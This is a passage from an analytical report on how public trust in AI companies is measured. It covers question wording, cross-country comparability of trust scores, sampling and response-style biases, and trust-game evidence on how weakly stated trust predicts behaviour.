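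Hou and colleagues' results fit the earlier experiments, although they did not ask about trust. Readers changed their minds when a text raised a new concern, but hardly at all when it put the same content in more human-like language. Pollsters should therefore worry more about any fact they add to a question than about their choice of verbs.

### Which facts about a company raise trust

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) ran an experiment with 600 people in Singapore, recruited through Telegram groups. Each participant rated 40 short descriptions of invented AI companies. The descriptions combined five traits, each at one of three levels, so there were 243 possible companies. The researchers set aside each participant's first 13 ratings as practice, which left 16,200 for the analysis.

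| What the description said | Compared with | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gives full explanations of how its AI works | Gives none | +1.82 |
| Envisions benefits for society and uses customers' feedback | Does neither | +1.52 |
| Follows international industry standards | Follows only its own | +0.62 |
| Trains its AI on a large amount of public data | Uses a small amount | +0.43 |
| Its AI works in a variety of complex environments | Works only in standard ones | +0.14 |

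By these estimates, a company with the worst level of every trait would score about 2.9 and a company with the best levels about 7. Following international standards raised the score more than four times as much as better technical performance did. When participants had to choose between a company with only the better standards and one with only the better technology, 71% placed more trust in the company with the better standards.

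The researchers called the performance trait "reliability", but they meant the range of conditions a product can handle. Even the worst companies made products that worked in ordinary conditions. Participants might have cared far more about performance if some of the products had failed.

The result matters because companies can easily produce several of these signs. Participants read that a company "provides full explanations" but never saw one, and Prissé and colleagues suggest that people value explanations even if they might not understand them. A company could publish a long technical document that few of its customers can judge, or announce that it follows an international standard, which takes almost no effort if nobody checks. Dishonest companies can do both as easily as honest ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, but either could still raise trust in a poll.

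In fairness to the participants, the descriptions presented every trait as a fact. A company that really disclosed how its models work would give its rivals valuable knowledge, and an untrustworthy company might well refuse to do that. Outside the experiment, people often have only the company's word that it has these traits. Stated trust may rise because a company has become more open or because it has learned to sound more open, and a pollster would record the same increase either way.

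### What people take "AI" to mean

Pollsters cannot control what a question brings to mind. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven repeated an Ipsos question in October 2025, asking 500 US adults whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others had pictured search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

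Answers differed more between people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, such as saving time, and the 36% who had also considered its effects on society. Among those who had considered only individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among those who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Their most common worry was job losses, followed by privacy and surveillance.

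Second Raven concluded that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The interviews cannot establish that, because nobody randomly assigned people to think about themselves or society. Someone who already dislikes AI may be quicker to mention job losses, and some people may have been justifying an answer they had already given. A fair test would have a random half of the sample consider their own lives before answering and the other half consider the country. Still, the interviews suggest that two people who give opposite answers may not disagree, because one may be judging how well a chatbot writes emails and the other its effect on office workers.

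In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like". They collected about 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The largest groups compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Only 57 people compared AI to a thief, usually because they thought it copied artists and writers, but this comparison strongly predicted low trust.

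The researchers also used language models to score how human-like and warm each comparison was. Age, gender, race, use of AI and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust in AI, and adding the comparisons and their scores raised this to 21%. The comparisons may influence trust, but people who already trust AI may also choose warmer ones. Over the survey period, human-like comparisons became 34% more common and the average warmth score rose by 41%, as people compared AI less often to computers and search engines and more often to teachers, friends and assistants.

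### One attitude or several

Survey questions that split trust into its components can still end up measuring one general attitude. The briefing by King's College London describes how researchers at PERITIA, an EU-funded project, wrote separate questions about people's willingness to rely on governments and scientists, and about the competence, motives and moral character of those governments and scientists. They then used factor analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rose and fell together. If people judged competence separately from motives, the questions on each would form their own group. Instead, all the questions about each government or group of scientists formed a single group, reflecting one general attitude, and the researchers advised combining the answers into a single score.

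The project did not ask about AI companies, but if its findings apply to them, someone who likes OpenAI will tend to call it honest and competent with little separate evidence for either. Asking about more companies might not help much. In the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, five underlying factors accounted for 65% of the variation in confidence across 18 institutions.

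But answers to two questions can rise and fall together and still have different averages. Suppose three people rate a company's competence at 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and its honesty at 2, 3 and 4. The ratings are perfectly correlated, so a factor analysis would treat them as one attitude. Yet all three people think the company is much more competent than honest, and a combined score would not show this. The Singapore experiment also suggests that people can tell traits apart when they have information about each one. Pollsters who combine the answers should therefore publish the separate averages as well.

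Most answer scales also fail to distinguish scepticism from active distrust. Sceptics withhold trust until they see good evidence, while people who actively distrust a company believe that it is behaving unethically, but both will choose "not much" or a low number. The company needs to respond to them differently, because an independent inspection might satisfy a sceptic, but someone who thinks the company is lying may suspect that it chose a friendly inspector. If the public moved from active distrust to scepticism, many pollsters would report no change.

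The choice between "trust" and "confidence" seems to matter little by comparison. King's College London cites research by Britain's Office for National Statistics that found almost no difference between the two wordings in practice.

### Whether constant wording is enough

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 academic papers that surveyed the public about AI. Thirty-eight did not report testing their questions on anyone first. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but they used the term inconsistently. Most of the 44 took a single measurement, and only one reported several rounds of the same survey.

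A deeper criticism of surveys is that researchers decide what to ask, often based on Western assumptions, and respondents cannot object to the question. When Gallup asks whether businesses use AI "responsibly", for example, respondents cannot explain what they take the word to mean.

The usual defence of an imperfect question is that it can still track change if pollsters keep its wording the same. Suppose Gallup's wording always leads an extra 5% of people to say that AI does more harm than good. The error affects every year's figure equally, so subtracting one year's figure from another removes it. Gallup recorded 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, and the question's wording did not cause the fall or the rise. Tahaei and colleagues left pollsters such as Gallup and Pew out of their review, though these organisations are good at repeating questions.

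A change in question wording may explain part of the rise in concern about AI in Pew's surveys. Roser reports that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Pew presents the results as one trend, but in 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew later dropped this explanation, whose fairly harmless examples may have made people less worried.

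Respondents can come to understand a question differently even when its wording stays the same. Gallup's figure fell between 2023 and 2025, overlapping with the period when Cheng and colleagues found that Americans were describing AI in warmer terms. People may have become less worried about the same technology, or they may have begun to picture a helpful chatbot instead of a computer. Pollsters could find out which by adding an open question about what respondents have in mind and repeating it in each survey.

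### A question with a company, a task and stakes

A pollster who wanted to know whether people trust a particular AI developer to put safety first could ask something like this:

> Suppose OpenAI finds that its next model could help criminals break into hospital computers. Fixing the problem would delay the launch by three months and lose the company customers. Do you think OpenAI would delay the launch?
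>
> Definitely / Probably / Probably not / Definitely not / I don't know enough to judge

The question names the company, describes what people would be trusting it to do, and states what both patients and the company could lose. It asks for a prediction and avoids the word "trust". Sceptics can say that they don't know enough, which separates them from people who are sure that OpenAI would go ahead. The pollster could ask random groups about different companies to see whether the name changes the answers. A second question could ask whether the company would find the problem at all, since a well-intentioned company may be bad at testing.

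The new question's mention of criminals and hospitals may itself lower trust, much as mentioning AI lowered trust in the police, so the pollster would need to give some respondents a milder example. The question also covers only one task, and it would become outdated quickly as companies and dangers change, so pollsters couldn't use it to track trust over a long period.

A more precise question would not give respondents knowledge they lack, so many would answer based on OpenAI's reputation or their feelings about AI in general. Even if 70% of people predicted that OpenAI would delay a release over a serious problem, someone would still have to check how it had acted when its own tests revealed one to judge whether it deserves trust.

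## Whether trust scores can be compared between countries

Surveys keep finding high trust in AI in much of Asia, Africa and South America, and low trust in rich English-speaking countries. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025, and found that 87% of respondents in China trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the UK and 32% in the US.

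Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compared trust in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, across 28 countries in April 2026. Each country's net score is the percentage of respondents who said they trusted the brand "to do the right thing" minus the percentage who said they didn't. Monthly samples ranged from 700 to 5,000 people per country. Nigeria had the highest score (80.4), followed by India (72.5) and Vietnam (59.6). The US scored 18.0, the UK 11.2, Australia 6.7 and Canada 3.0.

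The largest of these surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The study, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 37% of Britons trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, 10 points below the 32-country average.

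The Netherlands (10.0) and Sweden (10.5) scored lower than the UK, although Laughlin described distrust as almost entirely concentrated in the English-speaking developed world. Language therefore does not cleanly separate low-scoring countries from high-scoring ones. All 28 net scores were positive, so trust outweighed distrust in every country.

### How equal trust can produce different scores

Anyone who ranks countries by these figures assumes that people with the same attitude give the same answer wherever they live. Survey researchers call this condition measurement invariance. They describe each answer with a simple model:

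answer = intercept + loading × underlying trust + error

Underlying trust is the attitude the pollster wants to measure. The intercept is the typical answer of someone whose underlying trust is zero, and the loading is how far the answer rises when trust rises by one unit. The error covers everything else, such as a bad mood or a misread question, and averages out to zero over many people. A country's average answer is therefore its intercept plus its loading times its average trust. A difference in any of these three can make two countries' average answers differ.

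van der Meer and Ouattara (2019), in *Putting ‘political’ back in political trust*, set out three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last.

- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every country. If questions about honesty and competence reflect one attitude in Brazil but two in Japan, researchers have nothing common to compare.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Without it, a scandal that damaged trust equally in two countries could lower the average answer by two points in one and one point in the other.
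- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. A comparison of averages needs this level.

Suppose two countries, Eastmark and Westmark, have ten people each, with the same underlying trust in AI companies. They answer on Edelman's nine-point scale, where 6 to 9 count as trust. The loading is 1 in both countries and there is no error, but the intercept is 5 in Westmark and 6 in Eastmark, perhaps because people in Eastmark think it rude to give a low mark.

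| | Westmark | Eastmark |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying trust of the ten people | −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Intercept | 5 | 6 |
| Answers | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 |
| Average answer | 5 | 6 |
| Published trust score | 40% | 60% |
| Edelman's label | Distrust | Trust |

One point of politeness becomes a 20-point gap in the published score, because the two people in the middle cross the cut-off.

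The same reasoning can roughly estimate how much distortion would be needed to explain the gaps in real polls. If answers in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, Edelman's scores of 87% in China and 32% in the US correspond to average answers about 3.2 points apart. For the two publics to have equal underlying trust, their intercepts would have to differ by that much on a nine-point scale, which is hard to believe. Germany's 39% and the US's 32% correspond to averages only 0.4 points apart, which slightly more positive wording in the German translation could explain.

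### Tests on political trust

A pollster with a single question cannot test for invariance, because a high average could come from a high intercept or from high trust. Edelman's question about AI and Morning Consult's about ChatGPT both have this problem.

With several questions, a researcher can check whether the gap between countries is different on one of them. If Chinese answers were one point higher than American answers on four questions and three points higher on a fifth, the fifth would probably have a different intercept in one of the countries. But if some habit raised Chinese answers to all five questions equally, the questions would pass the test and the whole increase would look like trust.

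Political scientists have run such tests on trust in political institutions, a related attitude. Van der Meer and Ouattara applied the Rasch model, which ranks institutions from easiest to hardest to trust, to 161 national surveys from 119 countries. Under this model, the ranking should be the same for trusting and distrustful people. If most people find the police easier to trust than parliament, someone who trusts parliament should very probably trust the police too.

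Van der Meer and Ouattara's main analysis covered 32,125 people in 23 democracies, who rated six institutions. The model did not fit in any of the countries. The order of the institutions also differed between countries. The police came first overall but fourth in Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, while the national government came second in Chile and fifth in the Netherlands. In the European Social Survey, which uses a scale from 0 to 10, the model seemed to fit adequately in six countries, but it failed a stricter test in all six. They concluded that political trust is not equivalent across countries.

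However, the Rasch model is stricter than a comparison of averages requires, because it also requires every institution to have the same loading. The order of institutions can also differ between countries for good reasons. If Argentina's police are more corrupt than its courts, Argentines should trust the police less, and that would not mean that they understand the question differently.

Earlier researchers, who mostly studied European countries, used factor analysis, as the PERITIA project did. They usually found partial scalar invariance at best, meaning that some questions had equal intercepts across countries and others didn't. Many methodologists accept this as enough, because the questions with equal intercepts put countries' scores on a common scale. Results are worse outside Europe. Van der Meer and Ouattara report that Breustedt (2018) found a common structure in only 19 of 32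 countries.

Other researchers defend comparisons by adjusting the scores. A technique called alignment searches for the set of country averages that leaves most intercepts nearly equal and only a few far apart. This can make scores comparable when one or two questions work differently in a few countries. Alignment needs several questions, so it can't correct a poll that asked only one, and it can't detect an answering habit that affects every question equally.

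Van der Meer and Ouattara advised researchers who compare countries to check whether a result holds for several institutions. The broad pattern for AI does fairly well on that test, because it appears whether pollsters ask about the technology in general or about ChatGPT. The exact ranking of countries deserves less confidence.

### Sources of false differences

Translation can raise or lower one country's answers to a question even when the underlying level of trust is the same. In 2021, the French version of Edelman's questionnaire began to ask about trust in "authorities in general" instead of "government in general", and the firm did not notice until early 2023. Edelman then replaced three years of French results with estimates from a statistical model that correctly classified 89% of respondents in tests. In another survey, some words in the version for French-speaking Canadians appeared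 in English, so the firm had to contact those respondents again. Gillespie and colleagues used a common safeguard in which one translator put the questions into each language and another translated them back into English. This catches outright mistakes but not a correct translation that sounds slightly warmer than the original.

Answering styles are harder to detect. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, some prefer the ends of a scale and others the middle, and survey researchers have found that these habits vary between countries. Japanese respondents, for example, have a reputation for choosing the midpoint, which Edelman counts as not trusting. This may be one reason Japan comes last in the firm's index of trust in business, government, media and charities.

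Responses to Edelman's October poll may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Among Chinese respondents who trusted AI, 85% also agreed that generative AI was being forced on them "whether I want it or not", compared with 44% to 49% of those who trusted AI in the other four countries. Chinese employers and apps may push AI harder, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same result and would also raise the trust score.

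Another question in the poll does not have this weakness, because respondents had to choose between two opposite predictions and could not agree with both. A 31-point gap still remained. Asked whether business leaders would be fully honest with employees about job cuts caused by AI, 61% of Chinese respondents chose "fully honest", compared with 30% of Americans.

Another check is to compare trust in AI with trust in something else. In a separate survey for its 2026 Trust Barometer, Edelman asked about trust in business in general at almost the same time and on the same nine-point scale.

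| Country | Trust in AI | Trust in business | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 83% | +4 |
| Brazil | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| Germany | 39% | 48% | −9 |
| UK | 36% | 51% | −15 |
| US | 32% | 54% | −22 |

Subtracting trust in business from trust in AI reduces the gap between China and the US from 55 points to 26, so about half of the gap is not specific to AI. The subtraction removes differences in answering style that affect both questions, but it also removes any real difference in how much people trust companies. The remaining 26 points are therefore not an estimate of the true gap.

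Differences in people's general willingness to trust, or to say they do, cannot fully explain why scores vary between countries. In Edelman's survey, more Dutch respondents than South Koreans trusted business (65% versus 49%), but ChatGPT's net score in Laughlin's report was lower in the Netherlands (10.0) than in South Korea (47.1).

Pollsters could measure answering styles directly by describing the same invented company to people in every country and asking them to rate it. If Brazilians rated it a point higher than Germans, researchers could adjust for that difference when comparing the two countries' ratings of real companies. The method, known as anchoring vignettes, works only if people in both countries understand the description the same way.

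### People missing from the sample and people being careful

Only 35% of Kenyans and 39% of Nigerians use the internet, according to figures that Edelman publishes with its online survey. The firm acknowledges that its samples in such countries are younger, more urban and richer than the population. This matters because richer people report more trust. In Nigeria, average trust in the four kinds of institution was 85% among the highest-income quarter of respondents and 59% among the lowest-income quarter.

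If the 61% of Nigerians who are offline were as trusting as the poorest respondents, Nigeria's overall average would fall from 72% to about 64%, still well above the American figure of 47%. But offline Nigerians may be less trusting than those respondents, and another online survey could not test this.

The problem also affects the Melbourne study. Stanford HAI warns that the study's Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated. The study found that employees use AI more in emerging economies than in advanced ones, while data on whole populations show that adoption rises with national income per person. Online samples probably contain too many AI users, who may also be the people most likely to trust it. The differences in trust remained after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education. But an adjustment can only give more weight to the rural or less educated people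 who took part, and they may differ from those who have never been online.

The absence of offline people from the sample is a poor explanation for China's high score, since 92% of the population there is online. Trust in AI also hardly varied with age in China in Edelman's October poll, at 88% among respondents under 35 and 86% among those over 54. In the UK, the same age groups were at 59% and 18%.

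Chinese respondents may have another reason to give favourable answers. Edelman leaves out some questions in China and Thailand to avoid putting its respondents, or itself, in breach of local laws. In October it did not ask Chinese respondents whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI. People who know that some opinions are dangerous to express may give safe answers to the remaining questions, particularly if their government promotes AI.

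In the surveys that van der Meer and Ouattara analysed, respondents in several dictatorships with a record of severe repression, including Burundi, Sudan and Zimbabwe, expressed more trust in the president than in any other political institution. This gives some reason for concern about comparing trust scores between countries, although some respondents may have been sincere, since a government that controls the news can win genuine support.

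Fear cannot explain the wider pattern, because ChatGPT also scored highly in democracies such as India, Brazil and South Africa. Researchers could measure the effect of fear in China with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, while the other half see those four plus "I trust AI companies". The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the extra statement, and nobody has to reveal their own opinion.

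### Domestic and foreign companies

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Americans who are asked about AI companies are therefore judging mainly companies from their own country, while Canadians are judging mainly foreign ones. In its 2026 survey, Edelman asked how much people trusted global companies based in various countries to do what is right.

| Respondents in | Trust in companies from their own country | Average trust in foreign companies | Advantage for domestic companies |
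|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 75% | 44% | 31 points |
| Germany | 63% | 34% | 29 points |
| UK | 68% | 43% | 25 points |
| China | 90% | 73% | 17 points |
| US | 60% | 44% | 16 points |
| Brazil | 60% | 53% | 7 points |

Only about 300 to 375 people per country answered this question, which gives a margin of error of roughly 7 points at Edelman's 99% confidence level. Brazil's small advantage could be due to chance, but Canada's could not.

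Part of ChatGPT's low score in Canada may therefore reflect wariness of foreign, or specifically American, companies. Canadians might well trust the same chatbot more if a Canadian company had made it. Trust in foreign companies also depends on where they are based. Among respondents outside the company's home country, 52% trusted US companies and 44% trusted Chinese companies.

ChatGPT scores higher in Nigeria and India than in the US. A preference for domestic companies cannot explain this, because OpenAI is American and the preference should raise ChatGPT's score in the US. In China, people asked about AI may be thinking of Chinese products, so the preference could raise the score there. A pollster could isolate this preference by asking about the same American and Chinese developers in every country, as Morning Consult does with individual brands.

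### Real differences in experience and regulation

Some of the gap probably exists because people in emerging economies get more out of AI, which gives them a reason to trust it more. In the Melbourne study, 80% of respondents in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. Half had some training in it, compared with 32%, and 74% said they could use it effectively, compared with 51%. The online samples exaggerate some of these differences.

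Edelman's October poll suggests that such benefits affect trust within countries but do not explain all of the difference between countries. In Brazil, 86% of people whom generative AI had greatly helped to understand complex ideas trusted AI, compared with 50% of those for whom it had made no real difference. The gaps were similar in Germany, the UK and the US, but trust among people it had greatly helped was only 58% to 72%, so Brazilians trusted AI more even when they reported the same benefit. Trust may also lead to the benefits, because people who trust AI are more likely to give it a serious try.

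People in different countries also expect AI to affect them differently. Among the poorest quarter of respondents, 65% in the US and 71% in the UK thought generative AI would leave people like them behind, compared with 36% in China. A British worker who expects to lose from AI has a reason to be wary of the companies that develop it, even if their products work well.

Regulation could also make trust scores differ between countries, because someone in a country with strict and well-enforced rules can reasonably trust a company that would be risky elsewhere. Gillespie and colleagues found that confidence in institutions, including the belief that current laws make AI safe, predicted trust better than knowledge of AI or its expected benefits did. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the US, the lowest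 figure of any country surveyed.

But these are opinions about regulation, and most people in the Melbourne study did not know of any law or policy that applied to AI. Their view of whether the rules are adequate may largely reflect how much they trust their government. People who tend to give high ratings will also give them to both the law and the technology, which could strengthen the correlation. To find out whether regulation itself raises trust, researchers would need to compare actual laws and enforcement with the survey results.

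Changes over time are better evidence of real differences between countries. If each country's answering style and the survey's wording stay the same, neither can explain why trust rises in one country and falls in another. Between April 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT's net score rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives a change and fell in the US, Canada and Australia. Comparing the direction of these changes, unlike comparing their size, does not require equal loadings.

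Even trends within one country are hard to interpret when samples change. Edelman measured trust in AI in China at 78% in November 2023, 72% in its next annual survey (reported in *Insights for the Technology Sector*, 2025), and 87% in October 2025. The 15-point rise in about a year is far too large to be chance. Trust may really have risen, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, and Jones reported that China was one of the few countries where trust in technology companies rose in the 2026 survey. But the October poll was a separate study of five countries, so a different mix of respondents may also have contributed.

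### One company and 28 scores

Across Laughlin's 28 countries, ChatGPT's net score ranges from 3.0 in Canada to 80.4 in Nigeria. Even if every intercept and loading were equal across countries, most of that range would have to come from differences between the publics, because OpenAI is the same company, and equally honest, in all of them.

Nigerians and Canadians could differ in how much they trust ChatGPT and both be right, if they are trusting it to do different things. A Nigerian who lives far from a doctor may sensibly rely on it for medical information that a Canadian would get from a clinic. ChatGPT may also work better in some languages than in others, and some countries' laws may give users more protection.

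Those explanations do not apply to questions about how OpenAI behaves in private. If most Nigerians expect it to delay a dangerous model and most Canadians expect it not to, one of the two majorities is wrong, as in the example of Northland and Southland, and even a perfectly translated survey could not show which.

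## What people say compared with what they do

People risk nothing by telling a pollster that they trust or distrust AI companies. In O'Neill's example, people who said they distrusted the police but still called them showed more trust in their actions than in their answers. Behavioural trust is what researchers infer from how people act when they have something to lose. Economists often measure it by having people risk money on one another.

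### The trust game

*Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) describes a trust game played by pairs of Harvard students. One student, the sender, received $15 and could pass any amount of it to the other, the recipient. The researchers doubled the amount passed, and the recipient then decided how much to give back.

The sender started with $15, and any money passed to the recipient was doubled. If the sender passed on $4 and the recipient returned $1 of the resulting $8, the sender ended with $12. If the sender passed on all $15, the recipient had $30 to divide. Returning $20 would leave the sender with $20 and the recipient with $10, so both would gain, but the recipient could also keep everything. A sender who expected that would keep the $15. The amount sent therefore serves as a measure of trust, and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

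On average, senders gave $12.41 and recipients returned 45.5% of what they received, slightly less than the half senders needed to break even.

The students had filled in a survey three or four weeks earlier, which included a General Social Survey question about whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful". Students who said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only two of the 12 measures of trusting attitudes predicted the amount sent, and both were about strangers. Students who rejected the statement "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed with it. Past behaviour, such as lending money to friends or leaving the door unlocked, had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount sent, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

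Survey answers better predicted how students behaved as recipients. Those with more trusting attitudes gave back a larger share (a correlation of 0.34). Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people judge others by themselves, so an honest person expects honesty. If so, a poll about trust may partly measure how trustworthy the respondents are. Asking students directly how trustworthy they were did not help predict what they returned.

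This was a hard test for the survey questions, because 71% of senders handed over the full $15, which left little variation to predict. The sample was also small and came from a single university.

### Larger studies of trust in people

In *Measures of Interpersonal Trust* (2017), Carlin, Love and Smith analyzed data on 2,375 people in seven countries who had answered the General Social Survey question and played the trust game as senders. The correlation between their answers and the amounts they sent was 0.11, so the answers accounted for about 1% of the variation in those amounts. The paper also compared average results from 167 trust game studies in 36 countries with national surveys. The correlation rose to 0.22, and to 0.29 when the studies from each country were combined into one average. With only 36 countries, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 8% of the time.

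Carlin and colleagues expected survey answers and the money people send to be more strongly related across countries than across individuals. People in the same country play with the same kinds of strangers, so differences in what they send mostly reflect their personalities. But strangers in one country may be more trustworthy than strangers in another, and both survey answers and the amounts sent should reflect that. A correlation of 0.29 still leaves more than 90% of the variation between countries unexplained.

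People's answers are a weak guide to what they do, partly because the answers are unstable. When researchers in Spain and Colombia repeated the survey question after seven months, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.42 to 0.46. Correcting for this instability raised the correlation between answers and money from 0.11 to 0.17.

Specifying who was to be trusted made a much larger difference. In Spain, the correlation was 0.05 when both the question and the game were about an anonymous stranger, but averaged 0.40 when both specified the stranger's region or political party. This suggests that vague questions are a major reason surveys predict behaviour so badly, although other details might have less effect because party and regional loyalties are strong.

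*Trust and its determinants* (Murtin, Fleischer and colleagues, 2018) reports on Trustlab, an OECD project that ran the game with representative samples in France, Germany, Italy, Slovenia, South Korea and the US. Both players started with €10 or the equivalent, and the researchers tripled whatever the sender passed on. Survey answers and amounts sent were again only loosely related. Americans, for example, reported fairly high trust in others but sent less than people in any other country except Italy.

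Trustlab also investigated what the game measures. Participants played other games in which they could contribute to a joint project or give money to a stranger, and most of them played the trust game in both roles. The best predictor of the amount sent was how much someone contributed to the joint project, followed by how much they returned as a recipient. How much they expected the other player to return mattered far less. Survey answers, by contrast, depended mainly on generosity and on how trustworthy people expected others to be. Someone who sends €10 may just like cooperating, so the game is not a purer measure of trust than the survey. If trust means expecting someone to prove reliable, the survey question may even measure it better.

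### From strangers to companies

None of these games involved a company. Trustlab measured trust in government with a reaction-time test, which recorded whether people sorted words faster when "government" shared a category with "trustworthy" or with "untrustworthy". More people counted as trusting on this test than in the survey. Murtin and colleagues suggest that people understate their trust in government because expressing it has become unfashionable. People could understate their trust in AI companies for the same reason. But nobody in the test relied on the government for anything, and the higher count depends on treating even the slightest difference in speed as trust.

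Another OECD paper, *The accuracy of measures of institutional trust in household surveys*, checked whether survey answers were consistent and whether they correlated as expected with other social and economic variables. These checks are useful, but they don't show whether people who say they trust an institution are more willing to rely on it.

*Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Oksanen, Savela and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the subject with an online trust game played by 1,077 Americans. Describing the imaginary opponent as an AI or a robot did not change how much people trusted it, and the most trusted opponent was a robot called jdrx894. However, the game tested reactions to a label, not to a company that makes AI.

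Trusting an AI developer also differs from trusting a stranger in a trust game. Any recipient can return money, so the game tests goodwill, but a developer also needs the competence to find faults in its models. Customers may never learn whether a company kept their conversations private, whereas senders in the game see how much they get back. But companies have laws to obey and reputations to protect, which give people reasons to rely on them that they don't have with a stranger.

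The studies show that general attitudes are poor predictors of what an individual will do, and that questions about a specific party or past behaviour are better. A poll on trust in "AI companies" is therefore unlikely to predict who will use a chatbot, or for what.

### How large the gap is for AI

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of Americans said in March that they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Quinnipiac computer scientist Chetan Jaiswal called the contradiction striking. YouGov (2026) found a similar gap in its February poll with The Economist, in which 63% had used AI and 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. The gap was smaller among employees in the 47-country Melbourne study, where Stanford HAI reports that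 58% regularly or semi-regularly used AI at work and 53% trusted it for work.

The size of the gap depends on which answers count as use and which as trust.

| Poll | Use | Trust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 51% have used AI for research | 21% trust its information at least most of the time | 30 points |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | About 73% have used AI for something | 70% trust its information at least some of the time | 3 points |
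| YouGov | 63% have used AI | 35% trust it at least a fair amount | 28 points |
| YouGov | 23% use AI regularly | 35% trust it at least a fair amount | −12 points |
| Melbourne study | 58% of employees use AI at work | 53% trust it for work | 5 points |

People can trust AI some of the time and use it some of the time without contradiction, but that does not fully explain the gap between trust and use. In YouGov's poll, 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount. Even if all of them had used it, another 28% must have used it without that much trust. Regular users, however, could all be among the 35%.

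Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) looked for such a gap before ChatGPT existed, surveying 1,008 Americans in October 2022 for *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*. They showed each person several imaginary uses of AI, which varied in purpose, accuracy, independence from human control and who regulated them. Participants rated how much they supported and trusted each use. Support exceeded trust, most clearly for police surveillance. Participants' other answers suggested reasons including a fear of missing out, a belief that the benefits outweighed the risks, and a hope that later versions would be more trustworthy.

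Kreps and colleagues defined the paradox as a willingness to support or use AI that one does not trust, but they measured only support. A person can support police surveillance because she expects the police to watch somebody else. The reasons for this support are also uncertain, because someone who already supports a technology may agree with any argument in its favour.

### Why people use AI they say they distrust

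Low stakes could explain much of the gap. Suppose a correct answer saves someone *b* minutes, a wrong one wastes *c* minutes, and the chance of a correct answer is *p*. Using AI saves time on average if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, so *p* must exceed *c* / (*b* + *c*).

- For a recipe, a correct answer might save 10 minutes and a wrong one waste 5. AI is then worth using if it is right more than a third of the time.
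- For a dose of medicine, a correct answer might also save 10 minutes, but a wrong one might do as much harm as losing 1,000. AI would have to be right more than 99% of the time.
- If the person can check the dose on the packet in one minute, and this catches every error, AI is worth using if it is right more than 10% of the time.

Using AI shows only that someone's trust in it is above a threshold, which may be very low. Americans seem to use it less where mistakes are more serious. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% had used it for research and 20% for medical advice. People also need medical advice less often, so the stakes may not explain the whole difference.

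The ability to check answers helps explain why some students use AI heavily. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but readily relied on it because it was always available and nobody judged them. One student said she could check its answers privately and used it "way more than I probably should".

People who can check an AI system's output may still choose not to. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI system that helps researchers review academic literature. After a short session, 22 of the 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks.

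*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may have to rely on a system she does not trust much. For example, a manager may require an employee to use AI. This cannot explain most of the American gap, though, because only 27% had used AI for school or work projects, and people who use it to look up things they are curious about do so by choice.

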